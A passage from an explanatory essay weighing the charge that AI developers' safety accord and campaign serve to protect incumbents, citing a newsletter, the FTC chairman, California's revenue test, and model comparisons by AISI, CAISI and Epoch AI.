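The newsletter AI Central argues that the companies raising the alarm stand to gain from it. The accord asks its six signatories for safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, which the leading developers already have. It also suggests that lawmakers may eventually make these measures law. Open-weight developers, medium-sized companies and independent researchers would then have to pay for systems that the signatories had already built. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, has described the companies' safety campaign as a moat against competitors.

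The strength of this objection depends on the rule. California's revenue test places the main duties on large companies, so most challengers avoid them. A ban on releasing capable open-weight models would help the incumbents far more, because those models do similar work at a fraction of the price. The best supported of the five arguments is therefore also the one the largest closed developers could most easily exploit.

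Other critics suspect that AI companies want to slow down because they are tired of spending money on a race that none of them can win, a theory described in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. The journal is sceptical of catastrophe, but accepts that criminals and governments can do terrible damage with AI tools that have no will of their own.

A company's motive does not determine whether its warning is true. AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI made the comparisons of open and closed models, and none of them sells AI models. The objection is stronger against the evidence about automated research, because METR depended on Anthropic for access and Anthropic decided what the public could see. Amodei's list of costly decisions is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, but a company can sincerely believe in a danger and still prefer rules that suit it.

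Regulators are also examining the incumbents. According to AI Central, the Federal Trade Commission disclosed on 30 September, the day after the signing, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over how they contain their agents and what they tell the public. The accord is voluntary so far, and smaller developers have no duties under it. The charge of protecting incumbents would become much stronger if lawmakers imposed the accord's four layers on developers far smaller than its signatories.
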